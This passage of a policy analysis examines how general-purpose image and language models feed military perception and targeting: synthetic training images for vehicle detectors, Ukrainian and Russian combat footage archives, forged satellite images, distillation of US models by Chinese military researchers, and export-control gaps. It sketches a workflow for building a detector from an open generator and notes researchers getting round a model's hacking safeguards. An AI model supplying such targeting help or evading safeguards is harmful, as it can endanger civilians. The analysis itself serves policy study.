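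Some of the industry's claims are probably exaggerated. Jing'an Technology, another Hangzhou company, posted what it called a recording of two B-2 stealth bombers communicating, and later deleted it. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, suggested to the Inquirer that Chinese intelligence was under pressure after the US capture of Venezuela's president surprised Beijing, and that one way to respond is for companies to boast about what they can see.

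### Fabricated satellite images

General-purpose models can also produce false surveillance images. In March 2026 the Tehran Times, an Iranian newspaper, posted what it presented as a satellite picture of a destroyed American radar in Qatar. AFP reported that it was an AI-altered copy of a 2025 Google Earth image of a US base in Bahrain. Cars were in the same places in both pictures.

Forgery of this kind is older than generative AI. In 2014 Russia's defence ministry presented satellite images to support its account of the destruction of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine. The investigative group Bellingcat compared them with commercial images of known date and concluded that the ministry's images were weeks older than it had said. In 2017 the same ministry published pictures as proof that US forces were protecting Islamic State fighters, but one was a screenshot from a mobile game.

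Image generators make it easier to invent a whole place. In 2021 geographers led by Bo Zhao at the University of Washington used a neural network to turn a street map of part of Tacoma into satellite images in the style of Seattle and of Beijing. They did this as a warning, and also trained software to recognise the fakes. Such software tends to work best on images from the generators it was trained on, so it needs updating as generators change.

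Investigators can use geometry to check the shadows in an image, whichever generator may have made it. The length of a shadow is the height of the object divided by the tangent of the sun's elevation. With the sun 45° above the horizon, a 10-metre radar tower casts a 10-metre shadow, and at 30° the shadow is about 17 metres long. Anyone can calculate the sun's elevation from the place and the claimed time. An image generator doesn't perform this calculation, so its shadows may be wrong. But a forger who starts from a real photograph, as in the radar case, keeps the correct shadows on everything left unedited.

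The surest way to check a satellite image is to compare it with one of the same place taken on the same day by another satellite. Governments with their own satellites can obtain a second image, but journalists and the public depend on commercial companies. In April 2026 Planet Labs said that the US government had asked all providers to withhold images of the war zone indefinitely. The request was meant to deny Iran useful pictures, but it also made it harder for anyone outside government to check whether a picture of a burning base was real or forged.

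## How much general-purpose models change military capability

A higher detector score helps an army only if someone finds a vehicle they would otherwise have missed and can then act on it. Anyone who concludes that general-purpose models change military capability substantially, by way of training images, therefore has to accept four premises:

1. A shortage of labelled images limits what military perception systems can do.
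2. Generated images relieve the shortage.
3. The people who use image generators could not get the same help in another way.
4. Better recognition scores lead to better results in war.

Each of the four premises can hold for one army and fail for another. Someone who is 70% confident in each, and considers them independent, should be only 24% confident that all four are true.

### The growing supply of combat footage

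TNO's researchers worked with a few hundred photographs from the web, but armies with access to footage from Ukraine now have far more. The founder of OCHI, a nonprofit Ukrainian system that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews, said in December 2024 that it had collected 2 million hours since 2022 (The Japan Times, 2024).

Raw video cannot train a detector until someone labels it, and companies now sell labelled footage. In June 2026 the American company Enabled Intelligence offered more than 500,000 hours of labelled Ukrainian drone footage to approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries, according to DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026). The labels cover airborne objects, vehicle classes and activity on the ground.

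The company's chief executive, Peter Kant, said that the footage contains every kind of weather and terrain, and surprises that no simulation can replicate. He has a commercial interest in this claim, and the footage cannot cover every terrain because Ukraine has no jungle. He did not disclose who filmed it. Hours of footage are also a poor measure of how many useful examples it contains, because neighbouring frames look almost the same and labelling can range from a box on every frame to one tag for a whole clip.

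Ukraine has opened its collection of 5 million annotated frames to allies. In August 2026 it agreed to make Britain the first foreign country with access to Avengers Labs, the platform that holds them, according to *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026). The images come from thousands of cameras and infrared sensors and show tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. Germany had reached a similar agreement in April. *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that up to 12 British companies may train models on the platform.

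Russia started later. In March 2026 analysts told Euromaidan Press that Russia had only a patchwork of data systems, mostly for senior commanders, and that its past reliance on Western servers had limited how much drone video it could save. On 12 October the Russian defence ministry opened an archive of combat footage to developers. *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset*, published by the Ukrainian outlet Militarnyi, reports that more than 40 organisations have joined and all use one labelling scheme. The Russian daily Kommersant adds that the ministry plans to train its own models on the results that private developers send back. Both reports rely on the ministry's announcement, so the number of users is a Russian claim, and it does not show whether the archive is good.

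Armies with access to these collections no longer lack pictures of T-72s in Ukrainian fields. The collections are much less useful to an army worried about landing craft in the Taiwan Strait, or a vehicle that has never been to Ukraine. The shortage of labelled images therefore still limits perception, but mostly for equipment and places outside this war.

Labels have become harder to get than pictures. A developer of drone software for Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that he had enough raw data but too little clean, properly labelled data, and that labels mattered far more than the choice of model. Another said that spotting a Shahed attack drone at long range and tracking a small quadcopter at 200 metres are different problems that need separate training and tests. A large archive may hold plenty of examples for one and few for the other.

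General-purpose models can help with labelling even for an army that never generates images, because checking the bounding boxes they propose is far quicker than drawing them by hand. As real footage grows, armies have less reason to generate images but more footage that the models can help label. Someone still has to catch the models' mistakes, which in the Vals AI tests included marking civilians as targets.

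### Generators and their alternatives

Generated images help when training photographs are very scarce. With eight photographs of each vehicle, they raised the score of TNO's detector by 8 points. Their advantage over rendered images was only 1.3 points, or 4.9 with outline guidance, which needs 3D models, as rendering does. A generator works worst for the users with the fewest alternatives, because it has to invent the sides of a new vehicle that nobody has photographed.

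The gain from any one generator is usually smaller than the gain from having generators at all, because a team that lost access to FLUX could turn to Stable Diffusion or Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. In the camouflage experiment, however, a detector trained on Qwen's edited images scored 8.5 points higher than one trained on Flux.2's, an improvement that a team without Qwen would have missed.

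Open weights also give both sides of a war the same tool. If each adds 8 points to its detectors, neither gains an edge in perception, although vehicles on both sides become easier to find. That probably favours whichever side has to move less.

### From recognition scores to results in war

Recognizing a vehicle is one of several steps toward a result on the battlefield. Suppose 100 enemy vehicles are in an area and drones pass over 40 of them. A detector with 70% recall finds 28. Jamming and delays stop a quarter of the reports, so 21 reach someone who can act. If the unit has 15 munitions, it attacks 15 vehicles.

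If recall rises by 8 points, the detector finds 31 vehicles and 23 reports arrive, but the unit still attacks 15. An 8-point rise is a generous reading of TNO's gain, which was measured in mAP50, not recall. With 30 munitions, the better detector would let the unit attack 23 vehicles instead of 21. If the unit had kept the old detector but flown over 80 vehicles, 42 reports would have arrived and it could have used all 30 munitions. In this example, extra drones help more than a better detector.

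The example leaves out false alarms, which matter more when munitions are scarce. If nobody checks the detections, 15 munitions reach 10 real targets when two thirds of the detections are right, and 12 when 80% are. Generated images mostly helped TNO's detector name vehicles correctly, so they may contribute more to an army that is short of munitions and has to choose its targets.

A drone with a good onboard detector can also work with a much weaker radio link, because it can send labelled boxes of a few dozen bytes each instead of live video, which can take hundreds of thousands of bytes per second. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 paper from China's National University of Defence Technology on shrinking an image-processing model so that drones could analyse video after losing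 contact. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences ran a target-recognition model on field hardware in a simulated operation at sea. In both cases a small specialised model runs in the field, and a general-purpose model could at most help to train it.

Sensor quality limits what a model can perceive, however much synthetic data it is trained on. If a truck covers only three pixels, training on more generated trucks will not enable the model to tell what it is carrying. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found Chinese specialists worried about such limits. One, a senior figure in the Chinese sensor industry, wrote that China makes many kinds of sensor but that their quality is well below that of the best foreign ones. Others described difficulty telling military ships from civilian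 ones in crowded waters, and said that the volume of drone video was outgrowing the capacity of the links that carry it.

Adversaries also respond to detectors with camouflage and decoys. In TNO's tests, camouflage cut a detector's score by 30 points, and training on edited images recovered at most 13 of them. Decoys are a harder problem, because a detector that has learned the shape of a T-72 well will also identify a good inflatable one as a T-72. A score on a fixed set of test photographs measures performance only against an enemy who does not adapt. Generators could help by producing images of a new camouflage pattern soon after someone photographs it, but no published study has measured whether detectors can keep up with repeated changes by an enemy.

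Ukraine has the most experience, but even its figures cover only recognition. Its ministry reports that a system trained on Avengers data handles more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. The defence publisher Janes relays the ministry's claim that the system detects 70% of all targets in real time, whereas Antoniuk writes that the systems "help identify" about 70%. Janes's wording describes what the software finds, while Antoniuk's could include targets that people found with its help. Neither figure shows how many more vehicles Ukraine destroyed as a result, or how many targets it would have found without the software.

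### Four kinds of user

The four premises hold to different degrees for a rich state, a middle power, a force without recent combat experience and a poorly funded group. The estimates in the table come from applying the results of published experiments to each user's circumstances, and nobody has tested them directly.

| User | Alternatives to a generator | Likely gain from generated images | What else holds it back |
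|---|---|---|---|
| Rich state with a library of 3D models | Rendering, its own footage, paid labelling | Very small for known vehicles, larger with outline guidance | Checking and sharing what it already records |
| Middle power | Some 3D models, data from allies | Small to moderate | Access on another country's terms |
| Large force without recent combat | Rendering, exercises, web photographs | Small for known vehicles, unknown for battle conditions | No real battle to test against |
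| Poorly funded group | Web photographs | Largest in points, from a low base | Sensors, munitions, skilled people, test images |

US spending indicates that a rich state considers labelled images scarce. In 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) gave Enabled Intelligence a labelling contract worth up to $708 million over seven years, or about $100 million a year. DefenseScoop describes the work as a foundation of the agency's part of the Maven programme. The NGA probably would not have signed such a contract if it expected generated images to replace real ones soon, although it may simply be cautious.

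A middle power can use data it could not collect itself. Britain has agreed access to Ukrainian footage without fighting in the war, and NATO plans to let outsiders use some of its own data. *NATO launches data challenge to counter drone threats*, from the alliance's communications agency, NCIA, announces a contest that offers real operational data and €100,000 in prizes for software that merges data from several sensors into one picture of the air.

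British companies have to use the Ukrainian footage inside Ukraine's platform, which could make it awkward to combine with secret images of their own. The first British projects also have little to do with recognising tanks. One will turn fibre-optic cables into sensors, and the government expects the first technology from the agreement to protect a British base from protesters and spies. Another, according to Janes, will develop low-power chips for drones. A generator could still improve recognition of a middle power's own unusual vehicles by several points, since Ukrainian footage may not show them.

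Evidence about poorly funded groups is thin. Some of the Chinese scholars in Bresnick's study worry that AI-enabled equipment will spread to terrorists, but their worry is not evidence that it will. In theory, such a group gains the most from free generators because it has no 3D artists or image archive, but in TNO's experiment a model trained on eight photographs plus generated images still scored 12 points below one trained on 24 photographs alone. The group would also lack the hundreds of test photographs needed to find out whether the generated images had helped. Generated images mainly improved the identification of vehicle types, which matters less to a group that does not need to tell one kind of armoured carrier from another.

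### Chinese worries about data

China is the clearest case of a well-funded military that has not fought recently. In their CSIS report *Peace Disease* (2026), Jones, Heginbotham and Byman ask whether its armed forces are ready for battle. They point out that China has fought no major war since a border conflict with Vietnam nearly 50 years ago, in which it did relatively poorly (reported in Ma, 2026, *China’s military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons*).

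Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022, and 59 of them discussed obstacles. Of those, 20 had authors in the armed forces or their academies and 16 had authors in the defence industry. Several feared that China lacked the combat data to train intelligent weapons. Specialists also warned that exercises were smaller and less intense than real fighting, so a system trained on them might behave differently in a war, and described simulation as slow and expensive. Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy complained that some military data existed only on paper, so other units could not use it for training.

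Some authors doubted that a war would solve the problem. Battles are confusing and the enemy deceives, so nobody can be sure what a battlefield picture shows. This is also true of Ukraine's archive. If an annotator labels a burnt-out tank as a working one, or a decoy as a real gun, the detector learns the same mistake.

The proposed remedies included recording data more carefully, expanding small collections with simulated or altered examples, using methods that learn from few examples, and hiring commercial firms to process data. Image generators would suit the task of expanding small collections. But the articles end in December 2022, a few months after the first public release of Stable Diffusion, so they show that there was demand for such examples but not whether generators have since met it.

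Their testimony has other weaknesses. Bresnick notes that the authors may not know about secret programmes and may censor themselves, since openly criticising the armed forces can damage a career. Specialists who want money for data also have a reason to report a shortage. Still, an outside analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How China's PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT* reached a similar view. The analyst said that getting accurate data is a problem for both the United States and China, but probably a worse one for China because it lacks combat experience.

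Most of China's options for responding don't involve image generators. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, from the US-based National Bureau of Asian Research, predicts that better simulation will help prepare troops who have never fought and produce training data for future command software. The drawback is that a simulated enemy behaves as its designers expect. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* describes unusually explicit public requests from the Chinese military for surveillance and recognition tools, and infers that the military wants bids from commercial companies outside the traditional defence industry.

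Russia could be another source of data. Euromaidan Press speculates that Beijing might offer it cloud storage in exchange. A copy of the Russian archive would probably help China more than any generator, because it would show Western-made vehicles that Ukraine has used in combat.

China has plenty of pictures of American and Japanese equipment in peacetime. Enthusiasts photograph it, and MizarVision labels it in satellite images. China lacks pictures of that equipment as it would look in a war between them, dispersed, under nets and surrounded by decoys. A generative model can produce such scenes, but it relies on pictures of other wars, and a force that has not fought this opponent cannot check the result. The argument that users lack alternatives to generated images is therefore strongest for battle conditions, where it is also hardest to test whether those images help.

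### Personal data and the spread of targeting

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that commercial models are already covertly spreading military capability. Khlaaf and West work at the AI Now Institute, and Whittaker heads the private messaging service Signal. They think policymakers have concentrated on whether AI might help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and neglected intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance, where armed forces use AI now.

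Khlaaf and colleagues argue that anyone who can use a commercial model may gain surveillance and targeting capability that no government meant to give them. Their argument does not depend on generated images. Foundation models, their term for general-purpose models, learn from enormous collections that include personal information, some scraped from the web and some bought from data brokers. The models retain part of this information, and outsiders can recover some of it by querying a model repeatedly, without access to its parameters. Nobody has a reliable way to make a model forget. Armed forces can use personal information to decide whom to watch or attack. Khlaaf and colleagues recommend keeping personal data out of commercial models and perhaps separating military systems from such models altogether.

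Khlaaf and colleagues' main example is Gaza, where Israel used Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, three systems that depend on personal data. They argue that the systems' errors contributed to a large number of civilian deaths, and they state that none of the three is a foundation model. The example shows what targeting with personal data can do, but also that a state with its own surveillance files doesn't need a commercial model to do it. A commercial model would probably help most an adversary that has no such files, and even that adversary would have to trust whatever personal data the model had memorized.

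In another example, which 404 Media reported in 2024, two students used glasses to identify strangers. A commercial face-recognition service found web pages showing the person, and a language model then worked out the name, job and other details from those pages. The face-recognition service did the identifying, while the language model saved the user some reading. This saving would matter to a force that wanted to identify thousands of people.

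Khlaaf and colleagues also cite a proposal, reported by The Intercept, to use pictures from OpenAI's image generator DALL-E to help Pentagon computers "see" the battlefield and find targets. Using generated pictures as training images in this way involves almost no personal data. If a developer removed every name and face from a web collection, the pictures of tanks, snow and birch forests would remain, and a team could fine-tune a generator trained on them to depict a howitzer just as well. The remedy Khlaaf and colleagues propose would protect people from some kinds of surveillance, but it would hardly affect synthetic training images, simulated terrain or the reading of satellite pictures.

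There is better evidence for the warning that outsiders can copy a commercial model's abilities by training on its output, a method known as distillation. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that researchers with military or security links had used output from American models in this way. In one case, a military unit in Beijing could not routinely send secret source code to an outside model, so it had GPT-3.5 summarise software code and trained a Chinese model on the summaries. The Chinese model could then run entirely inside military networks. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close ties to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to write training examples for software that monitors social media.

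These cases involve code and text, and they show capability spreading through a model's general skills rather than through personal facts it had memorised. AsiaOne does not connect American models to the two projects on target recognition, where the researchers may have distilled a larger model of their own. Reuters counted documents, and a published paper is weak evidence that a military unit uses the software.

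The claim that commercial models spread targeting capability is in some tension with Khlaaf's view that such models are too inaccurate for targeting. Khlaaf and colleagues write that purpose-built narrow models do better at a given military task. Both positions can be true if what spreads is the practice of targeting with AI, whether or not it works. A force that trusts an inaccurate target list kills the wrong people, and it may kill more of them if the list is long and arrives quickly. On that reading, low accuracy makes the danger worse, and the measured gains in recognition scores are irrelevant.

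*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), written at OpenAI a few months earlier, makes the related argument that general-purpose models make it easier for states to convert civilian tools to military use. For example, a model that assists with medical diagnosis could help sort the wounded on a battlefield. Because the same model serves both purposes, a rival government can't easily tell what a country is preparing and may assume the worst.

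TNO's cheap adaptation of FLUX supports Hickey's point about cost. It also suggests that an observer who judged the threat by counting such projects would overrate it, because the generated images had only a small advantage over rendered ones. But Hickey is concerned with what governments believe about each other's models, and a government that sees a rival fine-tuning image generators on pictures of its tanks is unlikely to know how well the resulting detector performs.

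## What export controls reach

Governments usually try to keep technology from foreign armies through export controls, which require sellers to get a licence before sending certain items abroad. Officials designed most of these rules for machines and materials that cross a border once, but an image generator is a file that thousands of people may already have copied.

A dual-use item is a good, program or technology with both civilian and military uses, such as a thermal camera, which both firefighters and snipers can use. A list-based control applies to items on an official list, whoever the buyer is. An end-use control, also called a catch-all control, applies to an item because of who will use it or for what purpose, even if the item is not listed.

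Most export control lists are based on those of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree by consensus on a list of dual-use items and a list of munitions. These lists take legal effect only when a member writes them into its own law. The European Union copies the dual-use list into its dual-use regulation and leaves arms controls to its member states. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the dual-use rules, known as the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and the State Department runs the arms rules.

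According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), export controls can cover software that a control list names, or that someone has "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a listed item. Technology, meaning technical information or assistance, is controlled only if it is "required" to reach the performance that the list describes. States differ in how they interpret both tests. A general-purpose image generator normally meets neither, since nobody designed it for a listed item.

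The Wassenaar lists generally exempt software "in the public domain", meaning software that people may pass on without restriction. The American dual-use rules do not cover published software at all, even under their end-use controls. Open weights, which anyone can download, normally count as published.

### The control on geospatial training software

The United States once had a list-based control aimed at software for military perception. On 6 January 2020 BIS placed a new entry on its list under the number 0D521. BIS's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) required a licence for every destination except Canada, with an exception only for US government use. The entry covered software specially designed for training a deep convolutional neural network to analyse satellite and aerial images and point clouds, which are sets of measured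 3D positions. The software also had to meet all four of these conditions:

1. It has a graphical interface in which the user picks out objects, such as vehicles or houses, as positive and negative examples.
2. It makes the positive examples more alike by adjusting their scale, colour and rotation.
3. It trains the network to detect the object from these examples.
4. It uses the trained network to identify objects in new images by matching their rotational pattern with that of the positive examples.

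The law firm WSGR advised clients that software missing any one of the conditions was probably outside the control, but that separate programs meeting all of them together would probably count. On that reading, a training program run by typed commands instead of a graphical interface was outside, and so was one that trained a transformer, the newer type of network that TNO's researchers recommended for learning from synthetic images. The entry had no condition about making training images, so it would not have covered an image generator. Another law firm, Akin Gump, pointed out at the time that this was a narrow control by one country, not the general AI control that BIS was then considering.

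BIS (2012) created the series that included the number 0D521 as a temporary category for items that deserved control but fitted no existing entry. An item stays there for one year, and BIS can extend this twice if the government has proposed the control to an international body. A further extension requires a formal finding by the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Some commenters on the 2011 draft of the rule objected that three years was too long, but BIS replied in the final version that in rare cases it might be too short.

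The United States proposed the 0D521 control to the Wassenaar Arrangement within the first year, but the pandemic prevented a formal meeting in 2020 and left little time for discussion in 2021. BIS extended the control in January 2021 and again in January 2022, but no Wassenaar control followed. BIS's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) gave the pandemic as the reason for the second extension.

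BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, the official table of items in the series, gives 6 January 2023 as the date when the software would drop to EAR99 unless BIS reissued or moved the entry. EAR99 is the lowest level of control, for items that are subject to the regulations but not described on the list. BIS would have had to amend the table to extend the control again, but as of June 2026 the latest amendment was from January 2022. BIS did not create a permanent entry to replace the control either.

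The table still contains the full description of the software, so a reader could wrongly think the control is in force. BIS appears to leave expired entries in place, since the same table lists an epoxy entry that expired in November 2016.

China also dropped a control of this kind in December 2023, when it deleted "target featuring extraction and recognition technology" from its list of restricted exports, according to Covington's *China Revises Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2023). China's commerce ministry says it removes technologies that are no longer advanced, which may explain the change. By 2023 anyone could download free software for training a detector, so requiring a licence for one country's version would have achieved little.

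### One project, five things to classify

Suppose a foreign army asks a company with offices in Virginia and Rotterdam for software that finds an adversary's armoured vehicles in drone video. The company downloads an image generator with open weights and fine-tunes it on a few dozen photographs of the vehicles, which is enough because the generator already knows what landscapes and weather look like. It generates several thousand labelled images, trains a detector on them and the photographs, and installs the detector for the army. The likely treatment of each part, if the army's country is under no arms embargo, is as follows:

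| Part of the project | US rules | EU regulation and national arms lists | Wassenaar lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Outside the EAR as published software | Not listed | Exempt as public-domain software |
| Adapted model | Probably EAR99 | Probably not listed | No clear entry |
| Generated images | Probably EAR99 | Probably not listed | Could count as technical data |
| Detector | Arms item if made for targeting, otherwise possibly EAR99 | National arms list if specially designed for military use | Munitions list if specially designed for military use |
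| Building service | Needs State Department approval if the detector is an arms item | Depends on national law | Technical assistance counts as technology |

The base model is the easiest to classify. The exemption probably holds even if the licence forbids certain uses or the developer asks users to accept terms before downloading, because limiting what people do with a model is different from limiting whether they can pass it on.

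A closed generator would be subject to the EAR, and giving the army a copy of its weights would be an export. Letting the army use it through a website may not be an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act that would let BIS control such access.

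The adapted model is much harder to classify. SIPRI suggests looking for signs of intention at each stage of an AI system's development, and a training set of named armoured vehicles is a strong sign. But the model only produces pictures of those vehicles, and a video game studio might want the same file. The American definition of "specially designed" depends on whether an item has properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance described on a control list, and no list sets a performance level for pictures of tanks.

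But the munitions lists also cover software specially designed for developing other listed software. If the detector is on the list, a model adapted solely to train it could be too. An exporter in doubt can ask the State Department whether an item falls under the arms rules. The answer could depend on who else would use the file, so two companies with nearly identical files might get different answers.

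Whether export controls reach generated images depends largely on the word "required". SIPRI notes that technical data can include diagrams and models, and so could conceivably include training data. But data is "required" only if it is responsible for reaching the controlled performance. That is difficult to argue for generated images, because TNO found that they added little when the team already had rendered ones. A company could reasonably reply that other pictures would have worked almost as well. That reply is weaker for camouflage, where one generator's edited images helped much more than plain black bars.

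The company could also post the images on the web, which would take them out of the American dual-use rules. Doing this with anything that might be an arms item would be unwise, because the State Department can treat the posting itself as an unlicensed export. In 2013 the department told the Texas group Defense Distributed to take plans for printable guns off the internet while it considered their status.

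The detector is the part most likely to need a licence. The Wassenaar munitions list covers recognition and identification equipment specially designed for military use, and its software, while the US arms list covers targeting systems. A detector that steers a drone onto a howitzer fits both descriptions. It is less clear whether either list covers a detector that draws boxes on recorded video for an analyst, since journalists who count wrecked tanks could use it too. The old 0D521 control would not have settled this, because it covered software for training a network, not a trained detector on its own.

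American rules apply most broadly to the company's service. Helping foreigners design, develop or use an arms item is a "defense service" that needs State Department approval even if the company uses only public information, so using the free base model and web photographs would not remove the requirement. The EU regulation covers technical assistance mainly when it concerns items on the EU's own list and the buyer's purpose is prohibited, although member states may go further. The Rotterdam office would have to check Dutch arms law.

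If the army's country is under an arms embargo, the EU regulation requires a licence even for unlisted items when the authorities tell the exporter that the items may end up in military equipment, or when the exporter knows this and the authorities decide that a licence is necessary. This rule could cover the adapted model and the generated images, which might otherwise be exported freely. It is unclear whether the rule applies to the Chinese armed forces, because the EU's 1989 arms embargo on China is a political declaration and not a formal decision. American end-use rules do not depend on an embargo in the same way. They cover military intelligence services in countries including China and Russia, as well as named companies and institutes.

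No one would need these licences if the army did the work itself. Its engineers could download the base model, photograph the vehicles or collect pictures from the web, and train the detector in their own country. Only the published model would cross a border. TNO worked similarly, using its own staff in The Hague and a generator that anyone could download. Controls on the later steps therefore mainly affect armies that need to hire outsiders.

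### Enforcing and widening the rules

Even a clear rule is hard to enforce when the export is a file. SIPRI notes that such transfers are much less visible to the authorities, who must rely on methods such as audits with digital forensics to prove a violation. Some researchers and companies do not realise that they are exporters. A graduate student who emails an adapted model to a former colleague abroad, for example, would not usually seek legal advice first.

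SIPRI proposes that states explain when they consider training data "required" or a model "specially designed", and name the uses of AI that should trigger a control, such as integration in fully autonomous weapons. It also suggests new list entries for sensitive technologies such as facial recognition, and wider end-use controls for risky destinations and users.

The guidance would help the Rotterdam office with the adapted model and the images. A new list entry for military recognition software could remove some of the doubt about the detector, but it would probably have the same problems as 0D521. Developers can get around a description as precise as the four conditions by changing one feature, while a broad description could cover the software that counts cars in satellite pictures for retailers. SIPRI accepts that controls cannot cover every transfer of widely useful data and models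 without seriously harming trade. Wider end-use controls avoid the choice between a precise and a broad description because they apply to the buyer, but under American law they would still not apply to published models.

### Compute thresholds

A different approach is to control models by their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, rather than by their purpose. In January 2025 the United States introduced a control on model weights, numbered 4E091. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations whose weights the developer had not released, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

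The rule exempted open weights. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that it also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, so each stronger open release would have reduced the range of closed models the rule covered. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it.

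The EU's AI Act, which regulates safety and transparency in the European market rather than exports, uses training compute to decide which rules apply to a model. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and its provider must assess and reduce that risk.

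Developers of image models seldom publish their training compute, but it is possible to estimate it. The developers of the first Stable Diffusion models reported about 150,000 hours on A100 graphics chips, each of which can perform up to 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. If the chips ran at 30% of their maximum speed, a common assumption, the total is

150,000 × 3,600 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 ≈ 5 × 10²²

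For its first Cosmos world models, NVIDIA reported using 10,000 newer H100 chips over three months. The same calculation gives about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, but this covers a whole family of models and assumes that the chips never stood idle, so the largest single model probably took less. The table puts these estimates next to the thresholds:

| Model or threshold | Operations |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning for one hour on one H100 chip | 10¹⁸ |
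| First Stable Diffusion models | 5 × 10²² |
| EU threshold for a general-purpose model | 10²³ |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ |
| First Cosmos models, all together | up to 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Withdrawn US control on weights | 10²⁶ |

The American threshold for training compute was about 2,000 times higher than the estimate for Stable Diffusion. That model also falls below the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model, although people use it for almost every kind of picture. Large video and world models come much closer to the thresholds. Current closed video generators may exceed some of them, but their developers don't publish figures.

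A lower threshold would catch more image models but would still be a poor guide to their military usefulness. In the tests by Adamkiewicz and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced far better training images than FLUX or Qwen-Image, which are many times larger and almost certainly took more compute to train. Adapting a model also takes very little compute. An hour of fine-tuning on one chip uses a hundred million times fewer operations than the American threshold. Under the EU guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which is far more than fine-tuning on a few photographs uses.

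The AI Act would not apply to the detector in any case, because it excludes AI systems made or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes them. The exclusion does not cover the base model if its developer also offers it to civilians. The developer must then document the model and publish a summary of its training data, with lighter duties for open releases. None of these duties requires the developer to stop a foreign army from downloading the model.

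### The American letter of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department showed that it could control a general-purpose model without a list or a compute threshold. It sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could access its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown reports that the letter followed concerns that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later the department exempted certain trusted partners from the Mythos 5 requirement.

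One of the letter's two legal grounds was an end-use control on items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on this basis unprecedented, and notes that the letter treated remote access as an export, contrary to BIS's published advice. A customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn it. The firm also suggests that BIS could add a description of the models it is concerned about to the holding category that once contained 0D521. As before, the entry would expire after a year unless BIS extended it.

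The same method could work on a closed image generator such as Google's Imagen 3. If an army were using Imagen 3 to make training images, a letter could require Google to cut off foreign users within days, provided the courts accept that access is an export. A letter about Stable Diffusion would do almost nothing, because its developers cannot recall the copies on other people's computers.

### China's draft list

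On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and its science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. The draft also covers biotechnology and solar power, and was open for public comment until 15 November. CSET explains that this catalogue is separate from China's two lists of dual-use items. Since 16 October exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies in advance. This applies to selling or licensing intellectual property abroad and to changes of ownership that put the technology under foreign control.

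Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in a Chinese news magazine, gives the technical limits. The core technology of a large model would need an export licence if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters
- its abilities rank among the world's top ten

Separate limits apply to AI agents, including one based on the ability to coordinate 60 or more at once. The draft would ban outright the export of high-performance agents made specially or mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. The same ban would cover models that provide services after training on the state's most sensitive data.

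The ban on defence agents covers products built for China's own forces and seems intended to keep those products in the country, so it would not stop a foreign army from adapting a civilian Chinese model. The size limits would rarely apply to image generators. Qwen-Image, for example, has about 20 billion parameters, a hundredth of the limit. It is less clear whether the ranking condition would apply, because Rong does not name a ranking, and an image generator could be among the ten best of its kind without being among the ten best models overall.

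The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Rong counts three Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters (Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0) and expects the exemption to cover the open versions of the first two. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so its developer would need a licence to transfer it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, meets the ranking condition but is also exempt because its weights are open.

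The commerce ministry's spokesperson promised automatic licences for future open releases, granted almost as soon as the developer applies. The rules would cover installing a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad, except for small versions that run on a user's own device. Access through websites, apps and programming interfaces would stay outside the rules.

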